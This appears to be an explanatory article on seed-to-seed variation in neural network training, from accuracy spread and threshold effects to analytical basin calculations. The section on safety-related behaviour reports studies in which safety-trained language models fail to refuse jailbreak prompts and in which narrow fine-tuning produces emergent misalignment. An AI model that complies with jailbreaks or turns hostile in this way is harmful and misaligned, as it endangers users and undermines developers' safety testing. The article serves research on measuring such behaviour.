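# Predicting the distribution over training outcomes versus the outcome of a single training run

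## What is the difference between predicting one run and predicting the spread of runs?

Training a neural network is partly random. Two runs with the same architecture, data and code can produce different models, because chance enters at many points and small early differences can grow. Someone trying to predict the result of training can therefore ask how often each kind of model turns up across many runs, or which model one particular run will produce. The first is roughly like predicting climate, and the second like predicting weather. The difference matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because a developer often trains a large model only once and then has to use whatever model results.

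A *training setup* is everything developers fix before a run except the seed: the architecture, data, loss (a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are), optimizer, and hyperparameters (the optimizer's settings). The *seed* is the number a computer uses to generate a run's random choices. A setup's *outcome distribution* is the probability distribution over the trained models it could produce when the seed is chosen at random. A *distribution forecast* predicts that distribution without training the full set of runs, and a *single-run forecast* predicts what one particular run will produce before that run ends.

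### How training works, and where chance gets in

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random and the outputs start out useless. Gradient descent improves them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a small batch of training examples, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to increase the loss on that batch (the gradient), and moves every weight slightly the other way:

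θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t

Here θ_t is the full list of weights after t steps, g_t is the average gradient over the batch, and η_t is the step size. A long run repeats this update hundreds of thousands of times or more.

The starting weights θ_0 are the best-known source of chance, but *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several others. Software shuffles the training data, which determines which examples go in each batch, and often alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right (data augmentation). Some methods, such as dropout, switch off random parts of the network during training. Diffusion image generators add another source, since their loss uses fresh random noise at every step.

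The least obvious source of variation is rounding. Computers store numbers to finite precision and round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts, adds them up in parallel, and can combine the results in a different order on each run. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes training code that does so with little loss of speed. But Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that repeatability on one machine does not carry over to another. An ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip even generate three different random sequences from the same seed. The same seed therefore identifies a single run only if the hardware and software are also the same.

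How much does each source contribute? Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source, varying only that one. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for starting weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding, against 0.26 with everything varying at once. The contributions plainly do not add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has the same pattern for a language model with 300 million parameters: the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 with both. Independent, additive effects would have given about 0.0105. (Those are five runs per condition, so the small differences mean little.)

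Summers and Dinneen argue that runs differ because training itself is unstable. They changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and got nearly as much variation as from all the other sources together. If they are right, any disturbance is enough to produce about this much variation.

Whether rounding matters depends on the system and on what one measures. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every random draw held constant, so the runs differed only in rounding. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. The spread in FID was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when the seeds varied. Yet the final weights typically differed by 5–6% of their total size, so the runs produced different networks with almost the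 same score.

### Training as a draw from a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, take the randomness as the starting point and treat each training run as one sample from a probability distribution. They write θ*(D) for the weights that come out of training on dataset D. Since training is random, θ*(D) is a random variable, and its distribution is

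μ_D(A) = P[θ*(D) ∈ A],

the probability that the final weights fall in some set A. Nobody cares about most of what is in a list of a billion weights, so they add a measurement function m, which turns the weights into a quantity of interest: the loss on a test example, say, or a 1 if the model refuses a certain request and a 0 if it complies. The distribution of m over runs is m_#μ_D. (The # means that one carries the probabilities over from weights to measured values.) A distribution forecast usually aims at m_#μ_D for some chosen m, and only rarely at μ_D itself.

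The average of m over runs does not fully describe this distribution. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for the training example whose removal changes the trained models most. The example that most changed the whole distribution was different from the one that most changed the average prediction at a test point. Removing it moved the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more with each other.

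### When the seed is known, or the run is under way

Fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other random draw determines the result of a training run. Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, for image classifiers, repeated runs give the same network when the seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation are all fixed. A *known-seed forecast* therefore has one right answer. The sure way to find it is to carry out the run, which defeats the purpose of forecasting. Whether a method that takes less compute would work is a separate question.

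A forecaster may also want to predict how a run will end after watching the first part of it. How much the first part helps depends on when the outcome is settled. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly disturbed one copy, and then trained both copies on with identical random draws. Disturbing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same disturbance later in training was not. This suggests that a checkpoint from after the early phase should be much more useful for prediction than one from the start. But even after a network has settled into one solution in weight space, a checkpoint may not reveal every property of interest. Dufour and colleagues trained image generators for two million steps, and the ranking of seeds by FID only weakly predicted the final ranking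 until about step one million.

### How fine is the description?

How much detail a forecast has to contain is a separate question from what the forecaster knows about the run. A forecaster can try to predict the exact weights, the internal mechanism by which the network solves its task, its behaviour on some set of inputs, or the goal that an agent pursues.

Predicting a run's exact weights is almost always infeasible and usually unnecessary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The image generators with identical seeds had different weights but nearly identical scores.

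If a property takes nearly the same value in almost every run, it *concentrates*. Its distribution is then a narrow spike, and the distribution forecast and the known-seed forecast give practically the same answer. Loss on data like the training data is the standard example. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, write the loss as L(t, p, ω), a function of training time t, number of parameters p and seed ω. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of quite different sizes fell on a single curve, and for much of training the gaps between sizes were smaller than the ordinary variation between seeds. (The rescaling divides each curve by that run's own final value, so it does not predict the last bit of seed noise in the final loss.)

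Even a coarse property of a model can vary widely from one training run to another. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on synthetic statements about the geography of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task, using questions that stayed within one of two groups of cities, and tested it on questions that mixed the groups. Accuracy on the mixed questions, a single number as coarse as the loss, ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

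D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why runs can differ in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. If many different models do equally well on data like the training data, that performance does not determine which of them training returns, and they can behave differently on other kinds of data. Goals can vary in the same way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports on over 1,000 agents trained in a simple maze. When training left open which kind of object to prefer, changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference.

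### The error that a perfect distribution forecast leaves

The gap between the two kinds of forecast has an exact size. Let f be the value of m in a run that has not happened yet, and f̂ the forecast of it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting how changes to the training data affect a model, split the expected squared error like this:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

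The averages are over seeds. The formula comes from writing f̂ − f as (f̂ − E[f]) + (E[f] − f), squaring it, and averaging; the cross term drops out because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first part is the squared distance between the forecast and the average outcome, which better theory or more data can reduce to zero. The second part is the variance across runs, a property of the training setup. Ilyas and Engstrom call it the irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular run, because f is constant once the seed and every other source of randomness are fixed.

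For a run already under way, the remaining uncertainty about its outcome is the variance in outcomes among runs that look the same so far. Averaged over everything the forecaster might have seen, this variance is at most Var(f), but it can be nearly that large.

Suppose that 90% of runs learn rule A and 10% learn rule B. Both rules fit the training data equally well and give different outputs only on unfamiliar inputs. Let m be 0 for rule A and 1 for rule B. Across runs, m has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A forecaster who puts the chance of rule B at 10% has the distribution exactly right. If this forecaster predicts 0.1 for the next run, the first part of the error is zero, but the expected squared error is still 0.09. A forecaster who has to name a rule should name A, and will be wrong one time in ten. More work on the distribution won't reduce these errors, because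 the forecast distribution is already correct.

Suppose a test partway through training sorts runs into two equal halves, with a 2% chance of rule B in one half and an 18% chance in the other. The test helps someone choose which run to continue, but it only reduces the average remaining variance from 0.09 to 0.0836. The best guess for every run is still rule A, and that guess is still wrong for one run in ten overall.

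Yang and Park's models come close to this in practice. Only 15 of the 278, about 5%, generalized well by their threshold. The tenth of the models with the lowest loss included 2 of those 15, no better than a random pick. The tenth that scored highest on a simple test of internal representations, done before the second round of training, included 7. Even in that group, about three in four models did not generalize well, so the best guess for every model was still that it would not. The parallel is imperfect because Yang and Park drew their threshold across a continuous range of scores and did not find two separate rules.

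### What may vary

A distribution over runs is undefined until we specify what varies between runs and what stays fixed. Even varying "the seed" can mean changing the starting weights, the data order, or both. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of each of the others. A run's original performance didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. Fixing the starting weights and varying only the data order therefore samples from a different distribution than varying both.

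*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 Alignment Forum post by Hebbar and Hubinger, distinguishes variation across seeds from sensitivity to small changes in the setup. Its example of the latter is two laboratories that train language models with broadly the same approach but different implementation details. A property might be stable across seeds in each laboratory and still differ between them, so even a thousand reruns at one laboratory would not show what the other will get. D'Amour and colleagues warn that choices made for convenience, such as the schedule of step sizes, can change behaviour in deployment without affecting ordinary test performance.

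The widest version of the question lets the developer vary too, and with it the data, the architecture and much else. Models from different companies still share a good deal, which may limit how much this widens the spread of outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. This counts against treating each developer's model as an independent draw, but it is evidence only about wrong answers to test questions and does not settle whether goals or behaviour in unfamiliar situations are also correlated.

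## How much do runs differ when only the random seed changes?

How much runs differ depends on what you measure. Average accuracy on data like the training data usually varies by a few tenths of a percentage point between seeds. On unfamiliar inputs, accuracy across the same runs can range from 0% to 100%. When a model is only just large enough to learn a skill, some runs may learn it while others don't.

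### Average performance

The largest experiment on seed variation is in Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and repeated the training 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, changing only the seed. The full-length runs had a mean test accuracy of 94.42% and a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Some runs exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average.

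Keeping a lucky run would gain almost nothing. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was only average on the second. The lucky runs happened to suit the 5,000 images in the first half.

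The explanation is that a network's errors on different images are almost independent across runs. Let ε_i be the fraction of runs that get test image i wrong. For a general set of n test images, the variance of the error rate across runs is

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i) + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} Cov(i, j)

The ε_i(1 − ε_i) terms treat each image as a separate biased coin flip, and their contribution shrinks as the test set grows. The covariance terms measure how far errors on different images come and go together, and a bigger test set does not average them away. In Jordan's data they are close to zero. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%, so independence predicts that 21.97% of networks get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Coin flips alone predict a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the whole test set, against 0.149 in the real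 runs. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would be about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which makes the standard deviation about 0.03 points. (The same work derives a formula that predicts the test-set variance without thousands of reruns, at least for problems with two classes.)

Runs that differ only in seed therefore reach almost the same total accuracy but differ in which images they get right. Whether a given network gets that second image right is close to a toss-up.

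*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was packed into batches. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) fell from about 0.7 near step 1,000 to around 0.5 at the end of training, at step 143,000.

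Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a related pattern in the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Models trained with different seeds first became much more alike, then drifted apart, then slowly became more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Agreement was also more reliable on frequent words than on rare ones. This may be because the training data contains thousands of examples of a common word, so the seed affects its predicted probability much less than that of a rare word.

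Even average performance sometimes differs noticeably between runs. Two of the ten *PolyPythias* runs at the largest model size, 410 million parameters, had clearly unusual accuracy for that size, and they were the only runs in the study with sudden spikes in the loss during training. Two in ten is not negligible, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Jordan likewise found real differences in quality between runs when training was unstable. Repeating the fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) of the larger version of the language model BERT also produced models that differed in quality on new data, while repeating it for the smaller version mostly did not.

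Undertrained models also vary more. After four passes through the CIFAR-10 data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if errors on each test image were independent, and runs that scored well on one set of test images tended to score well on another. When Jordan raised the learning rate, real differences between runs appeared at the point where average accuracy started to fall. The near-constant accuracy in the main experiment therefore describes well-tuned, full-length training, tested on data like the training data.

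### Skills at the edge of what a model can learn

Researchers who study how skills change with model size usually train one model per size. Some skills then seem to appear suddenly, and researchers have long argued about whether these "emergent" jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with hundreds of seeds at each size. They trained the models on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them on problems of length 40.

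At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size. Someone who trains a single model at each size will see a sudden breakthrough if the runs switch from the failing cluster to the successful one, and a fairly smooth curve if they stay in the same cluster. Both kinds of curve appeared with the same data and hyperparameters.

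Highly successful runs appeared only in networks with at least three layers (with width fixed) or two attention heads per layer (with depth fixed). One-layer networks were perfect on sums of the training length but failed on longer ones, however wide they were. The outcome is certain below the minimum size because every run fails, but both clusters appear just above it.

The same thing happens in a real language model, with some caveats. Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and repeated the whole process 80 times for each data mix. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near 0%. With 10%, some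 runs stayed near 0% and the others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. Runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version didn't split this way at 10%, but did at much lower proportions of MMLU data.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The runs are separated mainly by whether the model answers in the required format at all, although some runs in the upper cluster had also recovered some knowledge. The 80 models share all their pretrained layers except the last, so they are an imperfect substitute for 80 separate pretraining runs.

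Could the clusters be an artefact of scoring? Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. If errors on each digit were independent, a model that got 99% of digits right would get about 67% of 40-digit answers entirely right, and one that got 90% of digits right would manage only 1.5%. A modest difference in skill would look like a gulf. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token and averaged over answers:

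error = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} max_i L_i(x)

Here X is the set of test problems and L_i(x) is the loss on token i of problem x. This score changes continuously with the model's predictions, but the runs still formed two clusters. The loss on MMLU at the 10% mix was also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). So the split is real, at least in these settings, and not an artifact of a discontinuous metric.

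Two clusters can make the spread between runs enormous. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p, and successful and failed runs have average scores μ_1 and μ_0. Then

Var(score) = p(1 − p)(μ_1 − μ_0)² + (average variance within a cluster)

The term with p is largest at p = 1/2 and falls toward zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the clusters sit at 0% and 100%, the standard deviation at p = 1/2 is 50 points, hundreds of times what Jordan found for ordinary accuracy.

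Small fine-tuning datasets can produce spreads of this size. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one on about 700 examples, with three to six seeds per condition. Some runs worked and others collapsed. In one condition with three seeds, the standard deviation was 48.7 and one run scored 0.9%. Three runs are too few to show how often collapses happen, as the paper acknowledges.

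The amount of data can also put a skill near the limit. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on 36-pixel black-and-white images with a hidden rule that divided the pixels into groups and required each group to contain an even number of pixels of one colour. Larger groups make the rule harder to learn because a model has to track more pixels jointly. Models learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Learning became unreliable for groups of six, and no model learned the rule within a million steps for groups of nine or more.

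These models were also memorizing their training images, and when memorization began depended on the number of images and hardly at all on the rule. With 4,096 images, it began after a little under half a million steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn the rule unreliably for groups of six pixels because learning it takes almost as long as it takes for memorization to take over. More data delays memorization, and models did not learn the six-pixel rule from 1,024 or 2,048 images but did learn it from about 4,000 to 16,000. Because the runs are spread over many combinations of rule, model and dataset, the study shows where learning is unreliable but does not give the probability of success there.

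### Rules and goals that the training data leave open

Even when a network has ample capacity and plenty of data, two different solutions may fit the data equally well. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studies such a case in small transformers that turn statements into questions. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

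The two rules gave the same answer on every training question, and every model scored 100% on new questions of that kind, whichever rule it had learned. A second test used sentences where the rules disagree, so a model following the English rule scores 100% and a model following the cruder rule scores 0%.

The outcome depended on a side task in which the models copied statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle (like "who doesn't sing" above), none of the 50 seeds learned the English rule. When all of the statements had one, the models strongly favoured the English rule. Qin and colleagues then trained 50 seeds on each of five mixtures of the two kinds of statement. Some runs switched between high and low accuracy on the test sentences throughout training. The runs that settled all ended at 0% or 100% accuracy, and some mixtures produced both outcomes.

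Variety in the data also mattered, and the seed had the most effect at intermediate levels, when the data was too varied to memorize but not varied enough to determine a rule. With fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures among the copied statements, models memorized those structures and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20, training was unstable and results differed between seeds. With 50 or more structures, all of them with a clause in the middle, the models reliably learned the English rule.

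In CIFAR-10, whether a run classified one image correctly was roughly independent of its results on the others. Here, the rule a run learns determines all its test answers together, so the covariance terms account for most of the variance between runs. Testing such a model on ten times as many sentences would measure its score more precisely but would not make the next run's score easier to predict.

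The maze agents whose preferences changed with the seed are a similar case. They show goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training as well as the intended one. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained the agents to reach a yellow line, then gave them pairs of new objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem, to test whether their goal was "line" or "yellow".

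For many agents it was neither. A computer image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking only at the red values, only at the green, or at both, and nothing in training favours one method over another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents against plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents with a clear preference divided roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how the same agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line. What looks like a preference for colour over shape is thus in large part an accident of which colour channel the agent came to rely on. (The remaining variation is unexplained.)

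The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects in 1,000 mazes per pair. Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another agent, Agent-2875, did worse than random movement when both objects were lines visible in a single colour channel.

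The search was likely to turn up at least one unique agent, because it covered 22 measurements per agent and used several methods for finding outliers. Still, Agent-439 did behave differently, and only its seed distinguished it from the other agents. One case in 512 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (95% interval). If such an agent occurs once in 512 runs, a study with ten seeds would have had about a 2% chance of including one.

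Robustness to small changes in the input can also vary widely between seeds, even when accuracy barely does. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They used a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot change the network's classification. At ε = 0.007, the program certified an average of 54.3 out of 100 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9, while the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 percentage points.

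If the images were independent of each other, the standard deviation in the number certified could be at most about 5. The actual standard deviation is nearly six times that, so a network tends to be certifiable on most images or on few of them. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and found a correlation of at least 0.966 between a network's results on the two. Seeds that do well on one half therefore tend to do well on the other, unlike in Jordan's accuracy experiment.

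The result was weaker on the other dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars that may show frost. The standard deviation was mostly 5 or 6, only a little more than independent images could produce, though it reached 11.8 at one value of ε. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.311. The program had five minutes per image, so some of the variation may be in how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

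### Safety-related behaviour in language models

The most thorough seed experiment on safety training came out in October 2026. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They trained two copies of each model to refuse harmful requests, changing only the seed for the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get around a refusal) 20 times.

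The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models in how often they failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, since the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which prompts a model failed on almost as much as pretraining on different data did. Chang and colleagues correlated the failure rates of pairs of models across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for two from different data.

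Much of the 0.811 correlation exists because almost any model refuses the plainest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. On a subset of prompts that combined known types of attack with known requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the average strength of each attack and the average difficulty of each request. The gap in correlation between sharing a run and sharing only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

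They also repeated one pretraining run twice, using its original seed but different hardware. The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original's and with each other, only slightly higher than for different seeds. The two repeats used the same seed, hardware and software, but their models had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. Rounding differences on the graphics chips were apparently enough to change a model's pattern of failures.

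These differences between runs limit what a developer can learn from testing one model. The type of attack that worked best on one model still worked best in 67% of pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. Even the overall failure rate is unreliable when only one model is trained per dataset. Comparing two datasets that way put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models for each dataset.

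There is less evidence on *emergent misalignment*, the finding that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on bad advice in many domains, with three seeds for each fine-tuned model. Three seeds are enough to show that the effect is common, but too few to find exceptions reliably. An outcome that happens in 10% of runs will be missing from a set of three about 73% of the time.

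Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested more models with fewer seeds. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds, and compared how well aligned the answers were on a ten-point scale. The insecure code made two of the models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, significantly more misaligned on both seeds. It did so for three models on only one seed, and for the other seven on neither.

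The scores are not strong enough to show that three of the models are balanced between two outcomes. Llama-3.1-70B had an effect of 0.99 points on one seed, which was not significant, and a significant effect of 2.06 on the other. Qwen3-235B, whose two seeds agreed, had effects of 1.02 and 1.21. The effect of 0.99 counted as absent and the effect of 1.02 as present mostly because of differences in noise. The same seed also gave the larger effect in all five affected models. This would happen by chance one time in sixteen, so it may be a coincidence, or that seed may have put the examples in an order that makes the effect stronger.

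Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models about every five steps during the 40 steps of fine-tuning, and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. For Qwen3-235B, the last copy without significant misalignment came at step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other. A developer who always stopped at step 20 could get an aligned model from one seed and a misaligned one from the other. Both runs ended up misaligned, so much of the difference between seeds may be in when misalignment appears.

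There is also some evidence against a split. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice just as well and stayed better aligned on other topics. They didn't find one. Apparent differences between runs shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that those differences were mostly measurement noise. The experiment varied the schedule and not the seed. Still, if Summers and Dinneen are right that almost any disturbance produces about as much variation as a new seed, different schedules should have exposed a second kind of outcome if it were common. (Their evidence is from image classifiers trained from scratch, and a short fine-tuning run may be much less sensitive.)

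### Why some properties vary and others don't

Runs that differ only in the seed can match on one property and vary widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such runs, which trained a language model to reason in Greek. All three models wrote all of their reasoning in Greek, but they failed to produce the requested answer line on 10%, 41% and 3% of questions. Presumably the training examples strongly determined the language of the reasoning but left more room for variation in how responses ended.

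The most important difference between the stable and unstable cases above is whether the training data determine the property. CIFAR-10 training directly targets accuracy, so accuracy on similar images hardly varies between runs. Nothing in the maze training distinguishes the red channel from the green one, and the agents differ from run to run. The grammar experiments are the cleanest evidence because they kept the architecture and training questions the same and changed only the copied sentences, which was enough to take the models from complete agreement to a split.

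The other difference is how close the model is to a threshold of capacity or data. Near a threshold, the training signal may clearly favour one solution, but only some runs reach it. The Qwen2.5 experiment isolates the effect of size. With the same 10% mix of exam questions, the smaller model's runs split between different outcomes, but the larger model's did not.

A larger model or more data of the same kind should eventually make a threshold split disappear, as it did for the exam questions and the six-pixel rule. More of the same data should do little for an open choice, since a million more mazes with yellow lines would still not determine which colour channel to use. Data on which the candidate rules give different results helps there, as does data that makes one of them much easier to learn. Some properties may involve both a threshold and an open choice. Emergent misalignment seems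 to depend on model size and the length of fine-tuning, and the narrow training examples also don't explicitly specify how to behave elsewhere.

Either condition can hold without a visible split into two clusters. The jailbreak results seem to reflect small differences between seeds on thousands of individual prompts, which partly average out in the overall failure rate. Unstable training can also spoil a run whose outcome the data would otherwise have determined, as with the two loss spikes in PolyPythias.

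Almost all of the studies with many seeds used small models, because large runs take so much computing. Chang and colleagues cite a set of ten pretraining runs at 7 billion parameters that each took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. In their own experiment, the gap in correlation between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The gap may shrink in larger models, but three sizes are too few to tell. For models of hundreds of billions of parameters, the seed comparisons here cover only fine-tuning, with two or three runs each, all starting from the same pretrained model. They leave out the variation between pretraining runs, which in the jailbreak experiment was by far the larger part of the variation in which prompts a model failed on.

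## Can the distribution be calculated from theory?

Repeating a training run hundreds of times is affordable only for small models, so it would be useful to calculate the outcome distribution without training. Mathematicians can already calculate it exactly for a few simple networks. For larger networks, theory mostly covers properties that vary little between runs, such as the loss. No one can yet calculate from theory the odds that a language model will learn one rule or goal rather than another.

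### Replacing the weights with a few numbers

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, calculate outcome distributions by tracking a few *summary statistics* instead of every weight. These are numbers computed from the weights that are enough to work out how training proceeds. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the usual method of training on small random batches, and here each batch is a single new example.

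Their simplest classification example has two clusters of points in N-dimensional space, with class 1 around μ and class 0 around −μ. The network has two hidden units. Unit i has N incoming weights, W_i, and for an input x it outputs W_i · x if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight v_i, adds the results, and picks class 1 if the total is positive.

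With N = 500 this network has 1,002 weights, but seven summary statistics are enough. They are the two outgoing weights, each unit's overlap with the cluster direction, m_i = W_i · μ, and three numbers that give the lengths of the remaining parts of W_1 and W_2 and the angle between those parts.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that, as N grows and the learning rate shrinks in proportion, the summary statistics u come to follow the equation

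du_t = h(u_t) dt + √Σ(u_t) dB_t

Here t is training time, the *drift* h(u) is the average direction in which training moves the summary statistics u, Σ(u) is the size of the noise from seeing random examples, and B_t is a continuous random walk. The equation holds only if h and Σ depend on the weights through u alone. If two networks with the same summary statistics can have different drift or noise, u must include more statistics.

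To get the outcome distribution from the equation, we work out how u is distributed over random starting weights, find the end points where u stops changing, and add up the probability of the starts that lead to each one. The set of starts that lead to an end point is its *basin of attraction*.

In the two-cluster example, the noise term vanishes for the main part of training when N is large, so the starting point alone determines a run's outcome. A good classifier needs one positive and one negative outgoing weight, so that one unit can respond to each cluster. The random starting weights have the same sign half the time, and those runs end with a classifier that misclassifies half the data. Each outcome therefore has probability 1/2, and the frequencies in simulated runs with N = 500 were close to that.

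### A network that usually fails, with known odds

The XOR ("exclusive or") problem is a classic task that a network without a hidden layer can't solve, because no straight boundary separates the two classes. In the version that Ben Arous and colleagues study, class 1 has clusters at μ and −μ, and class 0 has clusters at ν and −ν, where ν is perpendicular to μ. A network with four hidden units can solve the task if each unit responds to a different cluster.

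Such a network has 22 summary statistics. The equation for these statistics has 39 separate sets of points where the drift is zero, but only 24 are stable. The stable sets correspond to the 4! = 24 ways of assigning four units to four clusters. Each of the other 15 leaves at least one cluster without a unit, so the network has no basis for classifying the data points in any such cluster.

The starting weights determine which cluster each unit specializes in. If a unit's outgoing weight v_i starts positive, it stays positive, so the unit can only push the output toward class 1, and training makes it specialize in μ or −μ. Its overlap with μ starts very close to zero and grows in magnitude without changing sign. A unit with a negative outgoing weight specializes in ν or −ν in the same way. Each unit's cluster therefore depends on the initial signs of its outgoing weight and its overlap. These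 signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so each of the four clusters has probability 1/4.

With four units there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely ways to assign roles, and 24 of them fill all four roles. Training therefore reaches a good classifier with probability 24/256 = 3/32, or about 9%, and a poor one otherwise. Simulations with 500-dimensional data matched these probabilities.

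The same reasoning works for any number K of hidden units. Ben Arous and colleagues write the probability of success as a sum over the number of positive outgoing weights, which simplifies to

P(all four roles filled) = 1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K

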